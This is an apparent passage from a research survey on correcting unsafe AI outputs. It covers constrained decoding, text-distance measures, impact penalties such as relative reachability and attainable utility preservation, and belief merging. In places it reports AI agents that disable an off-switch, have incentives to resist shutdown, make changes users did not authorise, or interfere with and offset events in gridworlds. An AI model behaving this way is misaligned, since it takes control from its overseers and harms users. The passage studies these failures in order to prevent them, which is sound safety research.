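Among the changes that avoid dead ends, blocking makes the smallest change to each token's probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. Over the whole text, however, it makes a larger change than conditioning does, with a KL divergence from the original of at least 4.1 compared with 2.2. The robot filters in the previous section raised the same difficulty, because the smallest change to each command is not necessarily the smallest change to the whole flight.

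Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference between conditioning and blocking with a rule against the word "malaria". A text that begins "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" is likely to continue with the forbidden word. Conditioning makes such openings less likely, whereas blocking lets the model write them as often as before and then forces it to finish with some other word.

To match conditioning, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, without intervention, would then reach an acceptable ending. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, called this chance "expected future grammaticality", since their rules were grammars for code and other structured text. They asked a model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000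 and five-digit strings starting with 1. With blocking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because any string that started with 0 had to become 00000. Their remedy recorded the dead ends in earlier samples and used them to adjust later ones, but it reaches the conditioned distribution only in the limit of many samples.

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) made the method exact in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. Their program draws texts freely and discards unacceptable ones, as in ordinary conditioning. It also records every invalid token it could have chosen along the way and removes those tokens' probability from future draws. They tested it on 1,034 questions that a model had to translate into database queries. The queries returned the right result 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% with blocking, and the program needed 1.11 draws per query, compared with 2.06 for plain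 redrawing. A random-walk method from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) did about as well, at 56.9%, but used ten draws per query.

Speed remains a problem when the model rarely satisfies the rule. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small predictor to estimate the chance of a grammatical ending, and used it to adjust the probabilities of the tokens that blocking allows. Across 14 grammars for formulas, the better versions came four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than blocking did, measured by KL divergence. No version took more than 1.25 times as long as blocking. The results on database queries were mixed, with plain blocking the closest on one of only four test queries.

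Another approach is to train the model to suit the rule, so that blocking distorts its output less. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points across three tasks when the software always picks the most probable allowed token. Training alone can't replace a check at the time of use because, as Kim and colleagues note, ordinary fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. They also prove that, unless P = NP, for some models and easily checked rules, no efficient token-by-token model can match the conditioned distribution.

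These experiments concern grammar, where software can often spot a violation as soon as it occurs. Parys and colleagues find their method weakest when a violation shows up only late in the text, because each discarded draw then rules out very little. Many rules about harm probably have this problem, since a checker may have to read most of an answer to know whether it is dangerous. The gain in query accuracy also came from staying close to a model whose task was to write correct queries, so it may not carry over to a model that tends to propose dangerous doses.

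### How far apart are two texts?

A corrector that edits replies needs a distance between texts. Edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, counted in characters or words. Suppose a chatbot proposes, "It is safe to take these tablets with alcohol." Inserting "not" before "safe" makes the sentence true with one word edit. Changing "alcohol" to "water" does too, but the sentence no longer answers a user who asked about alcohol. "Avoid drinking while you are on this medicine" gives almost the same advice as the first correction, but nearly every word is different.

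Inserting "not" is useful here, but deleting it from a correct warning turns the warning into dangerous advice. The edit distance for that deletion is no greater than for correcting a spelling mistake.

Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning better. A neural network called a text encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Software then compares the directions of two embeddings, with a similarity of 1 if they point the same way. Embeddings often miss negation too. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for a group of scholars. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98, so the encoder treats the contradiction as a smaller change than the added emphasis.

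The likely reason is that embedding similarity mostly reflects topic, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues, and a sentence has the same topic as its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned an encoder on artificial examples, which significantly improved its results on negation tests and left its performance on general tests about the same. Before using embedding distance for corrections, a designer should at least test the encoder on pairs of texts that differ only by a "not" or a dose.

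A reply may be unsafe because of its meaning, so even a perfect measure of difference in meaning would not be enough to choose the correction. The corrector has to keep some parts of the meaning, such as the question the reply addresses, and change others.

### Small and large rewrites of harmful text

Kyungwon Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, tested how people judge small corrections. A language model rewrote each of 60 abusive or offensive English texts twice, once told to change only the marked harmful words and once allowed to rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared each pair without knowing which was which. They preferred the free rewrite for 39 texts and the local edit for 15, with no clear winner for the other six.

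On the 30 texts from a public dataset, the local edits were closer to the originals by an embedding-based score, 0.911 against 0.862, but they removed less of the toxicity. In one case the local edit deleted a swear word and left "You're a waste of space." In another, the model turned criticism into praise by changing one word, from "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment," and kept the advice to think before speaking.

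Free rewriting sometimes failed too. One text called someone a liar and a fraud, and the free rewrite turned this into a polite request to clear up a misunderstanding. Most raters preferred the local edit, which kept the accusation in milder words. Raters who chose a local edit most often said the other version had changed too much, while those who chose a free rewrite most often said the other version had left too much harm.

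The experiment is small, with one model and one rewrite of each kind per text. The two instructions also differed in more than one way, because only the local version told the model which words were harmful. The texts were abusive remarks, not dangerous advice from an AI. Still, the result counts against using textual closeness alone to choose a correction, especially since having the harmful words already marked gave the local edits an advantage.

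*TRACE* (2026) gives an idea of how large corrections to a model's own replies can be. Its editing method changed about 63% of the tokens in harmful replies. The most frequent edit from a harmful concept to a harmless one replaced instructions for cyberattacks with a refusal, though some harmful material about cyberattacks remained. The method also changed about 11% of the tokens in replies that were already safe, which a corrector that satisfied Vacuity would have left unchanged.

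Researchers can also limit the number of edits and measure how many texts become safe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does this for users' prompts by masking the words that contribute most to a prompt's unsafe score and filling the gaps with safer ones. A separate model then judges whether the result is safe. One rewritten prompt is a request for "the best ways to understand the concept of the universe", which is harmless but very unlikely to be what the user wanted to know. The test would still count it as a success, because the judge checks only for safety.

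## Measuring distance by effects on the world

If an agent drops the last four characters from a command to delete the folder "customers/old", the command deletes every customer's records, even though its text has barely changed. Conversely, two scripts in different programming languages may share hardly any text and still erase the same files. A designer who cares about results can instead predict each action's outcome and measure the distance between the outcomes.

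A distance that compares actions by their effects isn't a metric on actions, because two different actions with the same outcome are at distance zero. This does little harm if the description of the outcome covers everything that matters, since the overseer then has no reason to prefer either action. The bigger problem is that the corrector has to predict what each action will do, which isn't necessary when it only counts changed features.

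The designer also has to decide whether to measure distance from the outcome the proposal would have had, the outcome if the agent did nothing, or the current state of the world.

### Three points to measure from

Suppose the agent again proposes to delete old customer records without a backup or a notice. Of the 1,000 records, 300 belong to customers who have asked the company to erase their data. A colleague has scheduled a job that will erase those 300 tonight. The agent could stop this job, which the rule doesn't mention.

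We can describe an outcome by the number of live records tomorrow, records in backups and notices sent. The distance between two outcomes is the sum of the differences between their counts. The present state is (1000, 0, 0). The proposal would lead to (0, 0, 0) and inaction to (700, 0, 0).

| Correction | Outcome | Distance from the proposal's outcome | Distance from inaction | Distance from the present |
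|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 700, 0, 0 | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Back up and delete | 0, 1,000, 0 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Notify and delete | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 701 | 1,001 |
| Cancel and stop the colleague's job | 1,000, 0, 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |

Each reference point favours a different correction. Measuring from the proposal's outcome favours deleting the records and notifying the owner, which keeps nearly all of the proposal's effects, including the permanent loss. Measuring from inaction favours cancelling. Measuring from the present favours stopping the colleague's job, so the company would keep data that 300 customers asked it to erase. Backing up the records and then deleting them ranks last or joint last under all three measures, although it completes the task without losing anything.

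Only the distance from the proposal's outcome depends on the proposal. A corrector that measures from inaction or from the present returns the same action for every unsafe proposal made in the same situation, so it acts like a fixed fallback. If it measures from inaction, it always chooses to do nothing when the rules allow it, because doing nothing is at distance zero. Researchers who measure effects from a baseline therefore subtract a penalty for the effects from the task reward, rather than simply minimising the effects. A corrector could add such a penalty to the distance from the proposal.

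### Low impact as a goal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a reason to penalise change in general. Our surroundings are already fairly good by our own standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to make a powerful AI safe even if its goal was badly chosen. An AI that only wants to filter spam, for example, might shut down the internet. They proposed giving the AI the goal

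U = *u* − μ*R*,

where *u* rewards the task, *R* measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on *R*, so that no amount of success can pay for an enormous impact.

Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To compare worlds, they would choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

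*R* = max |P(*V* | on) − P(*V* | off)|,

where *V* is a full set of values for the variables and the maximum is over all such sets. If one set has a probability of 0.30 with the AI off and 0.34 with it on, *R* is at least 0.04.

Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities because small actions can have large but unpredictable effects. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the choice might decide a close election, but nobody could predict which way. The probability of each result hardly changes, so the penalty stays small. KL divergence would be infinite here because the AI is certainly on in one distribution and certainly off in the other.

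A low-impact AI may be useless, since even a helpful message changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the AI's official output from the penalty. The penalty would still limit the AI's other routes of influence, but it would not make the output safe. They also suggest dividing a task between two AIs. For example, one AI could compute the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, and the other could compute the vertical. Each AI's objective would cover only the case where the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate would have little impact.

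### Relative reachability

Counting where the records are stored made a backup look like a large change. It may matter more what people can still do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure this by how easily the agent can reach other states of the world. If the quickest route from state *x* to state *y* always takes *N* steps, the reachability of *y* from *x* is

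*R*(*x*; *y*) = γ^*N*,

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. (This *R* is not Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty.) Reachability is 1 if *x* and *y* are the same and 0 if there is no route. When chance affects the route, the formula uses the average of γ^*N* under the best policy.

A simple penalty would be 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*), where *s* is the new state and *b* is the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't return to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states *y*:

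*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where *n* is the number of states. States that become easier to reach add nothing.

Suppose the records can be live, archived or erased, and the colleague's job doesn't exist. The agent can archive live records, restore archived ones, or erase either. Each action takes one step, and γ is 0.9. In the baseline, the records stay live.

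- *Back up and delete* leaves the records archived. The reachability of "live" falls from 1 to 0.9 and nothing else gets harder to reach, so the penalty is 0.1/3 ≈ 0.03.
- *Notify and delete* leaves them gone. The reachability of "live" falls from 1 to 0 and that of "archived" from 0.9 to 0, so the penalty is 1.9/3 ≈ 0.63.

The three corrections that tied on Hamming distance now have an order. Cancelling is at distance 0, backing up is slightly farther, and notifying is much farther.

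### Attainable utility preservation

Reachability treats all states as equally worth reaching. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward that the agent could earn for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent the reward

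*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the task. The top sum is a distance that adds the absolute changes in what the agent can achieve, with one coordinate for each goal. Dividing by the bottom sum makes the result independent of the units of reward.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are looking up past orders and storing new data. If the agent does nothing, it can achieve 10 on the first and 4 on the second. After backing up and deleting, it can achieve 9 and 6, because lookups are slower but more space is free. After deleting without a backup, it can achieve 0 and 8. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is (1 + 2)/14 ≈ 0.21 for deleting with a backup and (10 + 4)/14 = 1 for deleting without one.

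| Correction | Relative reachability | AUP | AUP, counting losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back up and delete | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Notify and delete | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

If completing the deletion is worth 1 and λ is 0.5, backing up and deleting scores 0.89, notifying and deleting scores 0.50, and cancelling scores 0. If λ is 2, the same options score 0.57, −1 and 0. Backing up and deleting scores highest in both cases. But if the disk is too full for a backup, the agent notifies and permanently deletes the records when λ is 0.5, and cancels when λ is 2.

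### Interfering with others and undoing one's own work

Early experiments used gridworlds, small simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, and the state if it had skipped only its latest action. Turner and colleagues introduced the third baseline, called *stepwise inaction*.

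In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and AUP both made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would be irreversible. This is called *interference*, and stopping the colleague's erasure job is another example. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi alone under both measures.

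Another gridworld rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if the agent never acts, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline. With that baseline, most versions of the penalty made the agent rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this *offsetting*. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, at the step when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to put the vase back afterward.

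For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, judged by a standard hidden from the agent. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because a penalty that failed did not lead to reliably good behaviour at any of the eight weights. A success may depend on a weight that a designer could not have found without the hidden standard.

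Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds, with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. Full AUP, which measures from stepwise inaction, behaved well in all five. The version that measured from the starting state interfered with a moving pallet, and the one that measured from inaction rescued a vase and then put it back. They used thirty auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough for good results.

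Stepwise inaction has its own problem with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and after that its breaking is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to predict what would follow each action if the agent then did nothing, and to compare those predictions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that this isn't always enough. In their example, an agent must open a door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, inaction would lead to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

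They return to a baseline in which the agent never acted, but reward the agent for preserving its ability to do possible future tasks. If *V*ᵢ(*s*) is how well it could do task *i* from its actual state and *V*ᵢ(*b*) how well it could do it from the baseline state, the reward for that task in a world without chance is proportional to

min(*V*ᵢ(*s*), *V*ᵢ(*b*)).

This reward can never exceed *V*ᵢ(*b*), which the agent gets by following the baseline, so the reward alone gives it no reason to interfere. For example, looking up one of the 300 records is impossible after the colleague's job runs, so *V*ᵢ(*b*) for that task is 0 and stopping the job earns nothing. In the sushi gridworld, an agent that calculated this reward exactly never interfered, while one whose reward omitted the baseline interfered in every episode. An agent that approximated the reward with a neural network interfered 0.05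 times per episode, but it caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest of the other gridworlds.

Measuring from a world where the agent never acted brings back the risk of offsetting. To counter this, Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for every moment in which the task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and that many tasks have no single moment of completion. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave in place, from the by-products of getting there, which it should undo, but they had a method only for tasks with a definite goal state. For example, the vase's survival is a consequence of the rescue, and the open door is a by-product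 of the shopping trip.

These measures were designed for agents that plan over many steps. A corrector collects no reward, but its baseline can lead it to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent has taken a database offline and moved it to a new server, and now proposes an unsafe deletion. A corrector that compares outcomes with a world where the agent never acted would favour moving the database back. With a stepwise inaction baseline, it would leave the database on the new server, but it would also assign no penalty to leaving it offline.

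### SafeLife

Gridworlds have few states and usually one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it destroys the fragile green patterns in its way.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli compared AUP with a standard learning agent without a penalty. They scored side effects by the earth mover's distance between the green cells at the end and those that would have been there without the agent. AUP used only one auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network that had learned to compress the agent's view into a single number.

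| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the standard agent's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar |

Surprisingly, a goal unrelated to green cells still protected them. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so a penalty based on almost any goal can register the damage. They also tested a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state. In two tasks where only the agent changed the world, the agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent but earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. This supports measuring change from inaction, rather than from the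 initial state, when the world changes by itself. However, the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and the AUP agent stopped moving when λ was large enough.

### Agents that use software tools

Language-model agents change files, calendars and databases, where designers can list many effects directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks and counts every change the user didn't authorise. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one such change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Even on tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change. This measure needs no inaction baseline, because an authorised change adds nothing to the count, however large it is. But someone has to write down what the user authorised,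 and the count doesn't reflect how much harm a change does.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify tool calls by how far their effects can be reversed. Their experiments include a modern case of interference, in which an agent edits a file, a colleague then edits it too, and the system undoes the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy. The file matches its starting state, but the colleague's work is gone. Merging the versions saved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the merge program left the conflict unresolved.

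Other recent work keeps the older measures but uses them differently. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's value functions with scores from other evaluators and adjusts λ automatically after each observed loss. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes low impact one of five objectives in strict order of priority, with the task last. This avoids weighing impact against the task, but the ranking will favour doing nothing unless it tolerates some impact.

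### The value judgments inside the measures

The choice of baseline decides which effects count as the agent's. Krakovna and colleagues, in the paper on future tasks, use what happens by default, even if it is bad, because the agent doesn't cause it. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be safe. If an AI is driving on a motorway, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a penalty measured from inaction would apply to avoiding the crash but not to crashing. Both views are reasonable for different purposes. The default helps to identify what the agent caused, while a corrector that may fall back on the baseline needs it to be safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise separates the baseline for measuring impact from the value for judging performance.

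The designer also has to decide which states or goals to count. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback. Any measure of what remains possible also tends to favour keeping the records, because the company can delete a backup later but can't restore erased records. But the backup's existence already harms a customer whose data might be stolen in the meantime.

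The measure also depends on whose abilities it counts. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the reward for future tasks depends on the agent's own ability to do them. Such a measure would show almost no loss if the agent moved records to an archive that it can open but their owner can't, even though the owner would lose a great deal. Even experts may disagree about what is reversible. When a co-author of the tool-call classification reviewed 148 of its draft ratings, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, only 75 matched the draft. The differences partly reflected assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had seen the change.

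Relative reachability ignores gains in ability, while AUP penalises them as much as losses. Turner and colleagues argue for penalising gains with the case of an agent that expects someone to switch it off. If it disabled the switch, it would keep abilities that it would otherwise lose. This counts as a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In their gridworld with an off-switch, the version that counted only losses disabled the switch and full AUP did not. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages useful changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction and penalises only negative effects.

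The 300 erasure requests show why neither rule is right in general. A backup made before tonight would let the company retrieve 300 records it would otherwise have lost. The customers would object to this, but a measure that ignores gains would not penalise it. A measure that penalises gains would, but it would also penalise freeing disk space, which was presumably the point of the deletion.

### Can a measure of impact do without human values?

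Lindner and colleagues argue that impact measures don't free designers from specifying human values, because the size of an effect doesn't show whether it is good or bad. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen, the AI will prefer the toxic one. Changing λ doesn't help, because the AI will shut the plant down if λ is high and still prefer the reaction with less waste if λ is low. The AI would also have a reason not to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost. Designers can give AUP goals that distinguish good effects from bad ones, but they then have to specify human values, and avoiding that was part of the appeal of impact measures.

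A crude measure may still prevent the worst outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein don't expect each of their variables to be important or precisely defined. They want enough variables that an AI couldn't start to take over the world without disturbing some of them. The success of random goals in gridworlds and SafeLife supports this a little, since it suggests that very destructive actions interfere with most goals. But those experiments involved weak agents in simple worlds, and a powerful AI might do great harm while keeping the measured variables steady.

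The reply also depends on finding a suitable penalty weight, λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of λ that makes an agent both useful and safe may be narrow or may not exist, so one small reduction could take an AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. The gridworld results can't settle this, because nothing in a gridworld is dangerous enough for a single mistake to matter.

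Both arguments can apply to a corrector, but to different decisions. A crude measure of impact could help it reject a correction that would disrupt the whole company. Choosing between cancelling, backing up and notifying requires finer distinctions, which depend on how much the overseer values the records, the customers' privacy and the completed job. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact score as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, which would use the measure to find the decisions where human values are most needed.

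## Correcting toward several standards at once

One person may care most about the value of the records, another about the customers' privacy and a third about completing the job, and a correction may have to account for all three. Belief merging, a branch of belief revision, combines the conflicting beliefs or goals of several parties into one result that also satisfies hard constraints. For a corrector, the constraints are the safety rules. The parties might be the people an action affects, the principles in a company's policy, or the proposal itself.

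Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, survey the main methods. The most common kind works as follows:

1. Discard every outcome that breaks the constraints.
2. For each party, measure the distance from each remaining outcome to the nearest outcome that would fully satisfy that party, even if the constraints forbid it.
3. Combine the parties' distances into one score, and choose the outcome with the best score.

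If *G*ᵢ is the set of outcomes that would fully satisfy party *i*, the score of an acceptable outcome *s* is

*f*(*d*(*s*, *G*₁), …, *d*(*s*, *G*ₙ)),

where *d*(*s*, *G*ᵢ) is the smallest distance from *s* to a member of *G*ᵢ, and *f* is the function that combines the distances.

In the deletion example, cancelling, backing up and notifying were all one change away from the proposal. Suppose the team that ordered the job wants the records deleted, the records officer wants them to stay recoverable, and a privacy lawyer wants no copy to remain.

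| Correction | Proposal | Team | Records officer | Privacy lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Back up and delete | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Notify and delete | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Back up, notify and delete | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the corrector adds up the distances and leaves out the lawyer, backing up and deleting has the lowest total, 1. Including the lawyer raises that total to 2, the same as for notifying and deleting. Merging can therefore break a tie, but the result depends on who counts as a party.

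### Four owners and a tennis court

Konieczny and Pino Pérez give an example in which four people own a block of flats and may build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a private car park. Building two or more of them will raise the rent. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and don't care about the rent. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no increase. Owner 4 wants the court and the car park without an increase, which is impossible. The table gives the Hamming distance from each owner's wishes to each of the main outcomes, counting the rent increase as a fourth feature.

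| Outcome | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything, higher rent | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Court and car park, higher rent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Tennis court alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Car park alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Pool alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Build nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Building everything has the lowest sum, although it is as far as possible from what Owner 3 wants. Another function, *leximax*, gives priority to the worst-off party. It sorts each outcome's distances from largest to smallest and compares the largest, moving on to the next only if they tie. Building everything gives 4, 1, 0, 0, while the court alone and the car park alone both give 2, 2, 1, 1. Leximax therefore selects either the court or the car park, with no rent increase.

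Comparing only the largest distance would be too crude, because five outcomes would tie at 2. One of them, a tennis court with a rent increase, is worse for Owners 3 and 4 than the court at the current rent, and no better for anyone.

The number of owners affects the sum's result but not leximax's. If only one owner wanted everything, the sum would choose the court or the car park, as leximax does. Even a hundred such owners wouldn't change leximax's result. Adding the squared distances is a compromise between the two methods. With the original four owners, it chooses the court or the car park alone, but if eight owners want everything, it chooses everything.

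The distance matters as much as the function that combines the distances. In *Borda, Cancellation and Belief Merging*, Everaere, Fellah and colleagues consider it natural to weight features by importance. If the rent increase counts as two changes, building everything has a total of 7, and minimizing the sum selects the court or the car park. Suppose instead that the distance is 0 when an owner is fully satisfied and 1 otherwise. Building everything leaves two owners unsatisfied, building nothing leaves three, and every other outcome leaves all four. Sum and leximax then both select building everything. So if the distance doesn't measure partial satisfaction, a designer who picks leximax to protect the minority will get majority rule.

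### What the merging postulates settle

Merging has nine basic postulates. Six extend the AGM conditions to a group. For example, the result must give all parties what they want when the constraints allow it. A seventh requires fairness between two parties whose goals are both acceptable, so a result compatible with one party's goals must also be compatible with the other's. The last two require that if two groups deciding separately would have some choices in common, they choose exactly those when they decide together.

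As with revision, a theorem shows that a merging rule satisfies all nine postulates exactly when it picks the highest-ranked acceptable outcomes, using a ranking for each possible group of parties, and these rankings fit together in certain ways. For example, if two groups both rank *x* at least as high as *y*, the combined group must too.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that combining distances by the sum or by leximax satisfies all nine postulates, for any distance that is symmetric and is zero only between identical outcomes. The sum also satisfies a majority postulate, under which any group prevails if enough copies of it join. Leximax satisfies an *arbitration* postulate, which favours outcomes that lie between what two parties want. The nine postulates therefore allow both building everything and building only the court, and the designer has to choose the distance and the attitude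 to fairness.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez find the postulates sensible for goals as well as beliefs, and the theorem also holds when the alternatives are actions. But some of the postulates it assumes are doubtful when one of the inputs is an AI's proposal. The fairness postulate would give the proposal the same standing as the goals of a person it affects, which few overseers would want. The majority postulate would let enough copies of an AI outvote the people by making the same proposal.

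Merging may also change an acceptable proposal, which violates Vacuity. Suppose the agent proposes to notify the owner and delete the records, and the other parties are the team and the records officer. Leaving the plan alone and adding a backup both have a total distance of 1, so the corrector might add the backup.

Combining distances also assumes that one unit means the same for every party. Konieczny and Pino Pérez raise this problem for merging methods in which the parties attach weights to their beliefs or goals, and note that voting theorists strongly criticise the assumption. Here, Owner 3's distance of 4 counts as twice Owner 1's distance of 2, although nobody has asked how much either of them would mind. Leximax depends on the assumption as much as the sum does, because it compares the parties' distances to find who is worst off.

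### How much priority the worst-off should get

In *On Egalitarian Belief Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014) test merging rules against two conditions from welfare economics. Under one of these, the Pigou-Dalton condition, an outcome must rank higher than another if it reduces a worse-off party's distance and increases a better-off party's by the same amount, without the first party overtaking the second. The sum fails this condition because the transfer leaves the total unchanged, while leximax satisfies it.

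*Sen-Hammond equity* applies when two outcomes differ for only two parties and the same party is the worse off of the two in both outcomes. It requires the outcome that is better for that party to rank at least as high as the other. Everaere and colleagues prove that, if an increase in any party's distance always worsens the score, leximax is essentially the only way of combining distances that satisfies both Sen-Hammond equity and the nine postulates.

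The proof shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose three parties are at distances 10, 0 and 0, and the alternative would put them at 9, 8 and 8. Equity favours the alternative in two steps:

(10, 0, 0) → (9.5, 8, 0) → (9, 8, 8).

Each step helps the worst-off party slightly and harms one other party, who remains better off. With more parties, one can divide the gain into more steps. So anyone who accepts the condition for every pair must accept that a tiny gain for the worst-off can justify large losses for any number of others. An overseer who thinks (10, 0, 0) is better than (9, 8, 8) has to reject the condition, even though it looks reasonable for two parties.

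Everaere and colleagues think egalitarian rules are especially important when the parties are autonomous and might reject a result too far from their position. They consider the sum suitable for sources like sensors and databases. Majority methods have a further justification when the parties are trying to establish a fact. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches zero as the group grows. Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that this argument doesn't extend to goals, because there is no "true goal" to discover. A majority vote among engineers may therefore be good evidence of whether a backup is complete, but not of whether the company should keep it.

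### Compromises that nobody proposed

None of the owners asked for a tennis court alone. That result may be fine for a block of flats, but Konieczny and Pino Pérez say that when several doctors propose different treatments for a patient, it is better to choose one than to blend them.

Suppose one doctor prescribes drug X and the other prescribes drug Y. Each prescription is at distance 0 from one doctor's wishes and 2 from the other's, while giving both drugs, or neither, is at distance 1 from each. All four options have the same total distance, but leximax chooses both drugs or neither because their largest distance is smaller. If a rule forbids combining the drugs, leximax leaves the patient untreated, although both doctors agree that the patient needs exactly one drug.

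*Disjunctive* merging prevents this by requiring the result to satisfy at least one party fully whenever the constraints allow it. Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that this is equivalent to a kind of unanimity, in which the result must imply anything that every party's goals imply, such as "exactly one drug". *Disjunctive Merging* introduces two families of rules that meet the requirement. Quota rules accept outcomes that fully satisfy enough of the parties. Gmin rules compare outcomes by their distances to the parties, starting with the smallest distance, which is that of the best-off party.

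For the owners, any disjunctive rule must give one of two outcomes, building everything or building nothing. Gmin gives the first, which excludes building only the tennis court, though that may be the best compromise. Konieczny and Pino Pérez say that disjunctive merging is easier to justify for beliefs than for goals. For actions, much depends on whether parts of different plans work together. A tennis court is useful without a car park, but a database migration that follows one engineer's plan for the first half and another's for the second may destroy data.

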